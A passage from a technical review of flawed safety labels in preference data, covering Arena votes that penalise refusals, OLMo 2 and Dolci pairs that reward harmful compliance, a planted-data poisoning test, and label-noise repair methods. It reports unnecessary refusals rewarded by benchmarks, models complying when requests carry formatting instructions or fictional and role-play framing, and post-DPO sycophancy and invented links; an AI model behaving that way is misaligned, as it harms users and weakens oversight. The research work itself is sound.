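The method can't easily tell necessary refusals from unnecessary ones because it embeds only the answers. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" gets the same embedding whether the user asked how to make a nerve agent or asked for a poem. If the other answer is toxic, that is some evidence about the request, but a violent scene for a novel and a real threat may have similar embeddings.

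Including the prompt in the embeddings raised the AUC on Arena only from 0.712 to 0.713. At first this seems to show that nothing important was missing. But voters marked down refusals of flagged and unflagged prompts alike, so knowing the prompt may hardly help to predict the vote. It can still settle whether the vote was an unsafe label. (On HH-RLHF, a model that also allowed the prompt to change the effect of an answer's features did better, with an AUC of 0.674 instead of 0.647.)

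The team says that the refusals were correct in the pairs with the highest values, and gives four examples in which it labels the winning answer unsafe. In one, the user wants a story that hints at sex with a dog, and most developers' policies would probably support the refusal. In another, the user asks for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who seems to have eaten the other passengers. The winning answer is a black comedy in which the survivor says only that "the island provided". Many policies would allow that answer, and under those policies the refusal was unnecessary and the original vote was sound.

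If reviewers found that 250 of the 1,000 refusals were unnecessary, the flips would have corrected at most 750 labels and made up to 250 wrong. Movva and colleagues don't report how many refusals were unnecessary. Someone could get a usable estimate by checking 100 of the flipped pairs, with their prompts, against a written policy.

### What RewardBench 2 can and can't show

Training on spoiled labels could make a reward model favour unnecessary refusals, and RewardBench 2 is unlikely to reveal this. According to Malik and colleagues, each safety item has one answer that refuses and three that comply. The refusal is therefore the correct answer, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would pass nearly every safety item.

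At least one item even rewards an unnecessary refusal. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a prompt asking for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The answer marked correct declines on copyright grounds, and one of the answers marked wrong is a short outline of a fan-fiction episode. According to the audit, the request raises no safety concern. The audit flagged only six of the safety items, too few to account for the rise from 8.9% to 46.2%.

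The rest of the benchmark covers subjects such as maths, factual accuracy and staying on topic. A steady score there shows that the flips did no general damage, but it gives little evidence of how the reward model handles requests that merely sound dangerous. The original *RewardBench* (2024) would have been more informative here, because its safety section also tests whether a reward model scores an answer above a refusal when a harmless prompt contains an alarming word.

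The flips probably did not teach the reward model to prefer refusing in general, because it should then have passed far more than 46.2% of the items. On the rest, it gave the highest score to a wrong answer. Any new preference for unnecessary refusals is more likely to affect subjects close to the flipped pairs, such as dark or sexual fiction.

### From a reward model to a chatbot

Earlier work provides evidence that Arena's votes harm trained language models as well as reward models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared methods and datasets for preference training, and Movva and colleagues cite it for the finding that training on Arena data makes models less safe. Movva and colleagues' own analysis offers an explanation and identifies votes that could be responsible.

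The team trained a reward model on the flipped data but didn't use it to train a chatbot, so they didn't test whether the repair improves a chatbot's behaviour. Malik and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. They trained language models with 17 reward models and found that very low scores roughly predicted poor results, while reward models with overall scores from about 50% to 68% led to similar results. A high-scoring reward model often failed to help when it started from a different version of the underlying language model than the chatbot did, for example when the reward model started from Meta's own instruction-trained Llama and the chatbot from the Tulu version.

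Benchmark scores were a better guide when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. But the test's seven tasks covered areas such as maths, coding and factual questions, and none measured safety.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a chatbot, one on Arena's original votes and one on the flipped version, and compare their refusals on XSTest. If the flips work as intended, the copy trained on the flipped version should refuse more of the unsafe prompts and about the same number of the safe ones.

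## OLMo: tracing harmful compliance back to AI-labelled pairs

An AI judge, not people, labelled the data in this case. OLMo 2 is a family of language models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data along with its models. For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected 378,341 preference pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one.

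The case therefore tests whether replacing the crowd with an AI labeller removes unsafe labels. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (February 2026, revised April) found pairs in which the label favours a harmful answer over a refusal. There had been some reason to hope otherwise, because GPT-4o rated refusals far more favourably than Arena's voters did in Pasch's comparison.

Picking the best of several answers can produce labels that favour harmful compliance even when most models refuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose four models answer a harmful request, each independently has a 20% chance of complying, and the judge marks refusals down for not doing what the user asked. At least one model complies 59% of the time ($1 - 0.8^4$), and the judge then chooses a compliant answer. The rejected answer, drawn from the other three, is usually a refusal. It isn't clear whether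 GPT-4o misapplied the rubric or followed one that gave too little weight to safety.

### A harmless instruction that weakened refusals

Before DPO, OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Ai2 released a copy of the model from each stage. The SFT version with 7 billion parameters refused almost every harmful request in Xiao and Aranguri's test. After DPO, the model still refused these requests when they stood alone, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit on length. People often add such instructions, and a safety test of bare requests alone would miss the problem.

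To measure harmful compliance, the team took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini scored every answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the team counted answers scoring above 50 as harmful. The DPO model's answers were harmful 7.63% of the time, compared with about 25% for the version with 32 billion parameters. A human annotator labelled 500 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of them.

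The average hides large differences between prompts. In one example from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a blog post about the same study, the DPO model complied 95% of the time with the formatting instruction and never without it. (Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Aranguri works there.)

### Matching a change in behaviour to training pairs

To find the pairs behind this change, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text. They fed a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ to the SFT model and averaged its activations over the words of the answer. Call this average $\bar a(x,y)$. The behaviour vector describes how the model's answer to a test prompt changed during DPO:

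$$\mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(x, y_{\text{after}}) - \bar a(x, y_{\text{before}})$$

The datapoint vector describes the direction in which one preference pair pushes the model:

$$\mathbf v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(x, y_c) - \bar a(x, y_r)$$

Both vectors use the activations of the SFT model, even for the answer that the DPO model wrote, so that they are comparable. The team then measured how closely the two directions match with the cosine similarity:

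$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot \mathbf v_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert \mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf v_{\text{pair}} \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the behaviour vector is (3, 4) and the datapoint vector is (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Flipping the pair changes its vector to (−4, −3) and its score to −0.96. An unsafe label and a correct one on the same two answers therefore end up at opposite ends of the ranking.

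The activations for an answer also depend on the prompt before it, so the same refusal can have different vectors after a dangerous request and after a harmless one. This wasn't possible with Movva and colleagues' embeddings, which covered only the answers.

### What the clusters contained

These scores can also help find behaviours that nobody has thought to test. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 350 real user prompts and 350 training pairs, computed the score for every combination, and arranged the results in a grid. A clustering algorithm then reordered the rows and columns to put prompts and pairs with similar scores next to each other, and people read the resulting groups.

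Two groups were about style. In one, the DPO model had learned to put headings in bold, and in the other, to give longer answers to short greetings. Separate tests confirmed both habits. For example, the DPO model used about six bold markers per answer, while the SFT model used about one.

Another group contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused but the DPO model had complied with. The matching training pairs had a compliant answer marked as chosen and a refusal marked as rejected. Other pairs, which had strongly negative scores on the same kind of prompt, had the refusal marked as chosen. So the dataset contained some labels that favoured compliance and others that favoured refusal, and those favouring compliance had more effect on these prompts. The team found the same groups in eight larger random samples.

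The paper presents this as the discovery of the formatting problem, but according to Goodfire's post, the team first noticed the behaviour because the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M had such a distinctive format. The cluster mixed these prompts with other harmful requests, and Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have led anyone back to the formatting instruction.

### Ranking all 378,341 pairs

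For the full ranking, the team needed a cleaner description of the behaviour. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 answers from both versions of OLMo 2, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests where only the DPO model gave harmful answers, and only with the instruction. They then averaged the 150 behaviour vectors to get the probe.

Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction. It had little effect on bare requests, which suggests that the probe captures the specific behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

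The top of the ranking looks less specific. In all five of the highest-scoring pairs that Goodfire describes, a compliant answer was chosen over a refusal. Four involve crude or sexual comedy about real people or fictional characters, and the fifth is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Most developers' policies would probably support some of these refusals, but many would allow the poem.

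The bottom of the ranking, where the refusal is the chosen answer, has the opposite problem. One of the five lowest-scoring pairs rewards refusing to write a sarcastic review of inconsistencies in a children's TV programme, which is unnecessary under almost any policy. The score measures which way a label pushes the model, not whether the label is right. Xiao and Aranguri don't report how many of the top pairs would count as unsafe labels under a written policy.

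### Retraining on changed data

Xiao and Aranguri then removed or flipped the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the whole DPO stage, starting from the SFT model. They compared the probe with random selection and two other ways of ranking pairs:

- The gradient method, LESS, looks at how training on a pair would change the model's weights. It ranks pairs by how closely this change matches the one produced by the 150 harmful examples.
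- The LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, rates the toxicity of both answers. The ranking uses the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. The baseline, with no pairs changed, is 7.63% ± 0.36:

| Pairs changed | Random | Gradient | LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 removed | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| 12,000 removed | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
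| 30,000 removed | 6.67 ± 0.45 | 5.78 ± 0.41 | 3.61 ± 0.31 | 2.86 ± 0.23 |
| 3,000 flipped | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.89 | 6.38 |
| 12,000 flipped | 5.16 | 2.57 | 4.63 | 6.33 |
| 30,000 flipped | 4.96 ± 0.33 | 2.51 ± 0.28 | 3.73 ± 0.34 | 1.66 ± 0.19 |

The probe gave the best results when the team changed 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data. Removing these pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and flipping them cut harmful answers by 78%. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked pairs helped cause the behaviour.

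Flipping 30,000 *random* pairs also cut harmful answers, to 4.96% (random column), which is a reason to discount the second figure a little. Random flipping probably weakens everything that DPO teaches, including this behaviour. Compared with random changes of the same kind and size, the probe's changes reduced harmful answers by 57% for removal and 67% for flipping.

The LLM judge worked better than the probe for smaller changes. Removing only 3,000 pairs picked by the judge cut harmful answers to 3.48%, not far above the probe's result with ten times as many. Removing more of the judge's picks gave no further benefit, so it had probably found most of the pairs it could recognise. This is encouraging for AI labelling, because a smaller model could find many of these pairs when asked a narrow question about toxicity, even though GPT-4o had missed them when giving overall grades.

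With 3,000 pairs, flipping the labels did much worse than removing the pairs under every ranking, which is hard to explain. If a label is wrong, flipping it should help at least as much as removing it, because flipping takes away the push towards complying and adds one towards refusing. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected labels to overcome the noise, but that doesn't explain why flipping helped less than removal. Differences between training runs may be part of the reason, since each figure appears to come from a single run.

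The published intervals don't include that source of variation, and they look too narrow even without it. If all 12,000 answers behind the baseline were independent, its interval would be about ±0.48. Xiao and Aranguri say they resampled whole prompts, which should give a wider interval because compliance varies so much from prompt to prompt. Wider intervals wouldn't change the finding of large reductions, but they might affect small differences between methods.

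### Costs and side effects

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the LLM judge cost $500.

The $30 doesn't include building the probe. That involved sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests from two models, with and without an instruction, and using GPT-5-mini to score all 3.2 million answers for toxicity. Ranking the dataset with the LLM judge meant scoring only about 757,000 answers. At the same price per answer, building the probe would have cost over $2,000 in scoring alone. The gradient method used the same 150 examples, so it shares this cost. The probe is cheap for a developer who already has examples of the behaviour or wants to check several datasets for it.

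The side effects were small for removal and larger for flipping:

| Training data | Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, no DPO | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
| Original pairs | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 removed, probe | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 removed, random | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| 30,000 flipped, probe | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |
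| 30,000 flipped, random | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |

The model trained with flipped labels solved fewer maths problems and refused more safe prompts. But flipping random pairs had almost the same effects, so the choice of pairs doesn't seem to be the cause. DPO on the original data had halved unnecessary refusals, and flipping 8% of the labels undid part of that gain. The increases in refusals are uncertain, with standard errors of about two percentage points.

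### Which models wrote the harmful answers

Because Ai2 recorded which model wrote each answer, the team could look for models that appeared unusually often among the suspect pairs. In the probe's ranking, 1.9% of InternLM-2.5-20B's chosen answers fell in the top 3,000, compared with an expected average of 0.8%. The smaller InternLM and two Gemma models were also well above average.

A variant of the probe compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest score. It picked out two InternLM models, a Gemma model and GPT-4o. Removing every pair with an answer from any of these four cut the rate of harmful answers to 1.17% ± 0.19, the lowest in the study, without reducing performance on maths problems. GPT-4o had also graded the answers, so it was judging a pool that included its own, and 19,890 of its answers became the chosen answer in a pair.

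This repair is much less targeted than the others. The four models wrote the chosen answer in 92,622 pairs, so the team removed at least a quarter of the dataset. They didn't test removing four random models for comparison, and each ranking method produced a different set of four.

### Predicting what Dolci would teach

Tracing begins after the model has changed, but in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the change from the data. The paper came out in June. They did most of the work at Goodfire, which sells the method as part of its product Silico.

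The team studied Dolci, the dataset of 259,922 preference pairs that Ai2 used for OLMo 3. An AI judge graded the answers in some pairs. Others come from a heuristic called delta learning, which takes the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so a refusal can be rejected simply because the weaker model wrote it.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an SFT model, which gave them about 65,000 features. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). For a pair and a feature cluster $R$, they compute

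$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\big(\mathbf 1[g \text{ present in } y_c] - \mathbf 1[g \text{ present in } y_r]\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Take a cluster of ten features to do with refusing. If six are present only in the rejected answer, one only in the chosen answer and the rest in both or neither, then $u = -0.5$.

Next, the team sorted the pairs into 512 topics based on the features present in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Otherwise, labels within a topic would agree because the method had sorted the pairs by label. The final figure for each topic is the average of $u$ inside it minus the average outside. If $u$ averages −0.5 on requests for violent fiction and −0.1 elsewhere, the topic's figure is −0.4, meaning its labels penalise refusing more than labels in the rest of the data do.

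The subtraction removes irrelevant effects, such as chosen answers generally being longer. It would also hide a penalty for refusing that was equally strong on every topic.

The 512 topics and 814 clusters form over 400,000 combinations, and some will look striking by chance. The team therefore splits the data in half and keeps a result only if its effect has the same sign in both halves. Goodfire's public viewer for Dolci applies this filter by default. The filter is weak on its own, because a result that is pure noise passes half the time. Ranking results by the smaller of the effects in the two halves helps more, but someone still has to read the pairs.

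### What an R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci with DPO and sampled its answers before and after. For each feature cluster, they compared the difference between chosen and rejected answers in the data with the actual change in the model's answers. The R² was 0.9, so the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed.

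*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's post announcing the work, presents this as predicting which *behaviours* DPO will strengthen or suppress. The test measured only changes in features, and its prompts came from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of request.

A method can also have a high R² and miss the one change that matters for safety. Suppose there are 100 feature clusters. Ten concern style. Five of these rise by 10 points and five fall by 10, and the method predicts all ten changes exactly. Refusals also fall by 10 points, but the method predicts no change. The other 89 clusters stay the same, as predicted, so the R² is still 0.91.

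The team also ran the analysis in reverse, first grouping similar prompts and then comparing the chosen and rejected answers within each group. This version can find narrower patterns, but its R² was only 0.58. Many of the groups each contain about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

### Refusals that lost to fiction

The predictions did point to a safety problem. Bhalla and colleagues found Dolci pairs in which the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Many of the requests use a story as cover. For example, the user describes an invented world without ethics and asks the model to play a character who has to obtain something illegal, and the chosen answer accepts the premise.

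DPO on Dolci made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests in standard tests. It also made them refuse fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. The labels seem to have made the models refuse less in general, which is partly what a developer would want.

Ai2 (2026) confirms the main finding in its own account, but says only that Goodfire traced *part* of the decline in safety to Dolci's labels. That is a reasonable limit on the claim. (Ai2 isn't a neutral observer either, as it presents the study as an argument for its policy of open data.)

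A stranger cluster shows that an unwanted behaviour can arise without unsafe labels. It contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones politely decline. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. Ai2 presumably never meant to teach this, but most labelling policies wouldn't call for a refusal here, so the labellers were probably right to prefer the story.

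### Repairs that worked and repairs that didn't

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop DPO from weakening the models' safety. The most successful was reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes how much it counts. It adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \lambda\,\Delta s\big)$$

Here $m$ is the model's margin between the chosen and rejected answers, $\Delta s$ is how much more the chosen answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Every pair normally starts with a weight of 0.5. If the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and $\lambda\,\Delta s$ is 2.2, the weight falls to 0.1. If the chosen answer is the refusal, $\lambda\,\Delta s$ is −2.2 and the weight rises to 0.9, so a correct label counts nine times as much as an unsafe one.

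The team tested this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci, and the largest on an earlier Ai2 dataset. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. Removing pairs can only stop a model from learning something, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can make it refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO.

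Other methods worked less well. One added an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would link the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a habit. This did not consistently improve safety, and the team left it out of the results.

The narrower behaviours were harder to repair. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical theories of physics, recognised questions from well-known benchmarks, wrote more of the questionable fan fiction, and invented web links when asked for help with sensitive subjects. The best repair reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and even that was partial.

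In the fan fiction case, DPO still strengthened the behaviour after the team removed the offending pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. One reason the removal didn't work is probably that the model had already learned to write these stories before DPO. Other preference pairs that reward writing fiction could then have strengthened the behaviour.

Goodfire also cites a test in which the team planted the problem itself. The team changed about 5% of the training data so that the answers mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. Goodfire says its method found and removed the problem. The paper's experiment is mainly evidence for the removal, because the team built its goblin detector from examples of the behaviour it had planted.

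### Tracing compared with prediction

Both approaches require the preference pairs and the model as it was before DPO, which few developers release. Otherwise, they need different things:

| | Tracing after training | Prediction before training |
|---|---|---|
| Model after DPO | Required | Only to check the predictions |
| Prompts on which the behaviour changed | Required | Not required |
| Sparse autoencoder for the starting model | Not required | Required |
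| Test of whether the pairs cause the behaviour | Retrain without them | Train once as usual and once with a repair |

Tracing can miss any behaviour that the test prompts don't bring out. OLMo 2's weakness would have stayed hidden if nobody had tested harmful requests with formatting instructions. Tracing also compares the model before and after DPO, so it can't find a harmful habit that DPO left unchanged.

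*Where do LLM values come from* points out that some other methods for predicting a dataset's side effects depend on the researcher knowing what type of behaviour to look for and choosing the right test prompts. Prediction doesn't, but it can miss a pattern that is too rare to stand out or that doesn't correspond to any feature. It also covers only the dataset under study, so an audit of Dolci's preference pairs alone wouldn't have revealed the fan fiction in the SFT data.

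The two approaches point to a similar weakness in OLMo 3. Xiao and Aranguri applied their clustering to the 7-billion-parameter version and found a group of harmful role-play requests to which the model gave harmful answers 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% afterwards. They chose the prompts because the model's answers had changed, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Role-play is close to the fictional framing that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci. Aranguri worked on both studies, and neither reports whether the two methods identify the same pairs.

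## Flipping labels on purpose: how errors reach reward models

In real preference data, nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong. To study the effect of errors, researchers can take labels they trust, flip some of them and train a reward model on the result. Because they know how many errors they added and where, they can measure how much those errors harm the model. Most of these experiments flip labels at random, and their fairly reassuring results don't apply to errors concentrated on refusals.

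### What random errors cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They treated whichever answer a larger reward model scored higher as the better one. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before DPO.

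At noise rates below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The error bound from Chowdhury and colleagues may explain why most of the damage occurs at high flip rates. Offsetting the noise with their corrected loss takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A dataset of fixed size can be large enough for the first few increases, but it quickly becomes too small after that.

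Later experiments also found moderate losses. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a larger drop of 8.7% on a test of general instruction following, after flipping only 20% of the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones, about half of which would be right by chance, lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

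These are mainly measures of general quality, so they don't show how many *unsafe* labels a dataset can tolerate.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion). Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. But the average margin between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

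The Bradley-Terry model predicts this for uniform noise. For weak preferences, the margin should halve at a flip rate of about 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures. The ranking stays the same, so a developer who checks only accuracy will hardly notice the noise.

Annotators may not notice it either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. Participants objected in only 9% of these cases, and many cited the swapped answer's content to justify it. An annotator's comment can help an auditor tell a slip from a considered judgement, but this experiment suggests that a comment collected after the choice is weaker evidence than it seems.

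### Where the errors fall

Gao and colleagues also varied the kind of noise. In one version, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In another, errors were more common when the two answers had similar scores:

$$P(\text{label is correct}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, and a larger $\gamma$ produces more errors. The third version added random error to the scores themselves. All three versions did similar damage at the same error rate, so the team concluded that the damage depends on the rate of errors rather than their type.

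That conclusion doesn't cover errors that turn most labels against the better answer on some kind of pair, as happens when annotators vote down 80% of correct refusals. Because $\Delta$ is positive, the formula always gives the better answer at least a 50% chance of winning. The other two versions do too at the rates tested, so none of the three could produce such errors.

Wu did test this more dangerous kind of error, by flipping every label in a chosen group. After the labels were flipped on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. The figure was 20% when a random 30% were flipped, and 23% when the pairs with the largest margins were flipped. The 23% is oddly low, since reversing the clearest preferences should do at least as much harm as reversing close calls. Wu argues that close pairs contribute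 more to what a reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

In general, a small share of wrong labels on particular pairs can do more damage than the same share spread at random.

Methods that tolerate random errors may fail on patterned ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping HH-RLHF labels at random with flipping them by answer length, which taught the model to prefer shorter answers. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels by length, a version of DPO designed for noisy data did worse than ordinary DPO.

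### SEAL: reading a reward model's preferences from its scores

A reward model trained on flawed labels may learn some of the errors but not others. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find out which errors it learned, using only the model's scores and a description of each text.

GPT-4 Turbo first checks every dialogue in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, refusal, eloquence and sexually explicit content. The team then fits a linear regression to the reward model's scores:

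$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \text{error}$$

Here $t$ is one of the two texts in pair $i$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts share, mainly the prompt and the earlier conversation. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues call it the feature's imprint.

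They compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The first was trained on summaries, answers to web questions and synthetic instructions, and the second on the same data plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first reward model gives a harmless text only a 30% chance of being preferred to an otherwise similar harmful one, and the second gives it an 89% chance. So training on HH-RLHF produced a clear preference for harmless text, despite the dataset's questionable labels.

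However, an imprint is an average over the whole dataset. If the effect of harmlessness were −1.39 on 1% of pairs and 2.09 on the rest, the average would still be about 2.06. To find such a reversal, an auditor would have to estimate the coefficient separately for different kinds of request, including those that should be refused under the labelling policy.

Revel and colleagues also looked at where the second model's ranking contradicts the human labels, which happened on 26% of the pairs it had trained on:

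| Ranking before training on HH-RLHF | Ranking afterwards | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the label | With the label | 26% | 74% |
| With the label | With the label | 48% | 86% |
| Against the label | Against the label | 18% | 34% |
| With the label | Against the label | 8% | 47% |

When the reward model never learned to rank a pair as labelled, GPT-4 Turbo usually ranked it against the label too, so these pairs are a sensible place to look for mistakes. But GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of all pairs, so the percentages in the last column can only describe the other 27%. The paper is also inconsistent about which answer GPT-4 Turbo preferred when one was more helpful and the other less harmful. It states that helpfulness came first, then gives a rule that puts harmlessness first.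 The disagreements between GPT-4 Turbo and the labels are therefore weak evidence about safety in particular.

A bigger limitation is that this comparison finds only the errors a model did not learn, so it misses those that most annotators share. The imprints, broken down by kind of request, are better for finding these shared errors.

The team tested whether style alone could change a ranking by having a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The second reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71% on the reworded texts. When the chosen text became less positive in tone, the odds that the model would stop agreeing with the label rose by 13%. A reward model can therefore disagree with a correct safety label because the safer answer is less positive in tone.

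### SAFER: finding the pairs that teach safety

SEAL needs somebody to list the features beforehand, whereas *SAFER* finds them by training a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activations. The reward models were based on Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and trained on about 102,000 pairs from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

The autoencoder has 16,384 features, far too many for anyone to read. To narrow them down, the team adds up each feature's activity over all chosen answers ($h^+$) and all rejected answers ($h^-$) and computes

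$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. It prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. If $C$ is 400, a feature with a total of 900 in chosen answers and 300 in rejected ones has an $s$ of 0.375. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest values from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 that got a 5. Features with a positive $s$ count as safe and those with a negative $s$ as unsafe.

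The team uses these features to score every preference pair. For each answer, they subtract the activity of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones and divide by the answer's length in tokens. The pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer gets 0.5 and the rejected one −0.3, the pair scores 0.8, and swapping its label would change that to −0.8. The highest-scoring pairs most strongly teach the model to prefer safe answers, while the lowest-scoring pairs teach it little about safety or teach it to prefer unsafe answers.

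The team removed the lowest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the rest and tested them on the safety section of RewardBench. For comparison, it also removed pairs at random:

| Share of pairs removed | 1B, lowest scores | 1B, random | 3B, lowest scores | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30% | 92.30% | 94.86% | 94.86% |
| 2% | 93.06% | 92.57% | 95.41% | 94.59% |
| 4% | 94.20% | 92.97% | 96.46% | 94.32% |
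| 6% | 93.33% | 92.03% | 95.56% | 94.73% |
| 8% | 93.38% | 92.84% | 95.95% | 94.73% |
| 10% | 93.42% | 91.22% | 95.76% | 94.05% |

Removing 4% worked best for both models and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary chat. The team thinks larger cuts also discard rare borderline cases that the model would have learned from. A model can't do well on this test just by favouring refusals, though it could on RewardBench 2.

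Still, the gains are less than two points. For the smaller model, scores varied by 1.75 points when pairs were removed at random. The paper also reports two different results for removing 8%, and the lower ones (92.86% and 94.83%) would leave little or no improvement. Nobody checked whether the removed pairs were mislabelled, and the team tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

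The method also relies on the labels to identify which features are safe. This is reasonable for PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels rarely favour the unsafe answer. In Arena's votes, a feature for refusing would be more active in rejected answers, so the same procedure would treat refusing as unsafe and put the pairs that reward it at the bottom of the ranking.

### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

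A developer can keep every label and change the loss to allow for errors, instead of looking for the wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how to do this for uniform noise.

Let $m$ be DPO's margin for the answer that is really better, meaning its implicit score minus the other answer's. A correct label contributes the loss $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, and a flipped label contributes $\ell(-m)$. The aim is a new loss that equals $\ell(m)$ on average, even though the developer can't tell which labels are flipped.

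One way to build it is to combine the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label, using weights $A$ and $B$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the pair contributes $A\,\ell(m) + B\,\ell(-m)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is flipped, and the two terms change places. The average is

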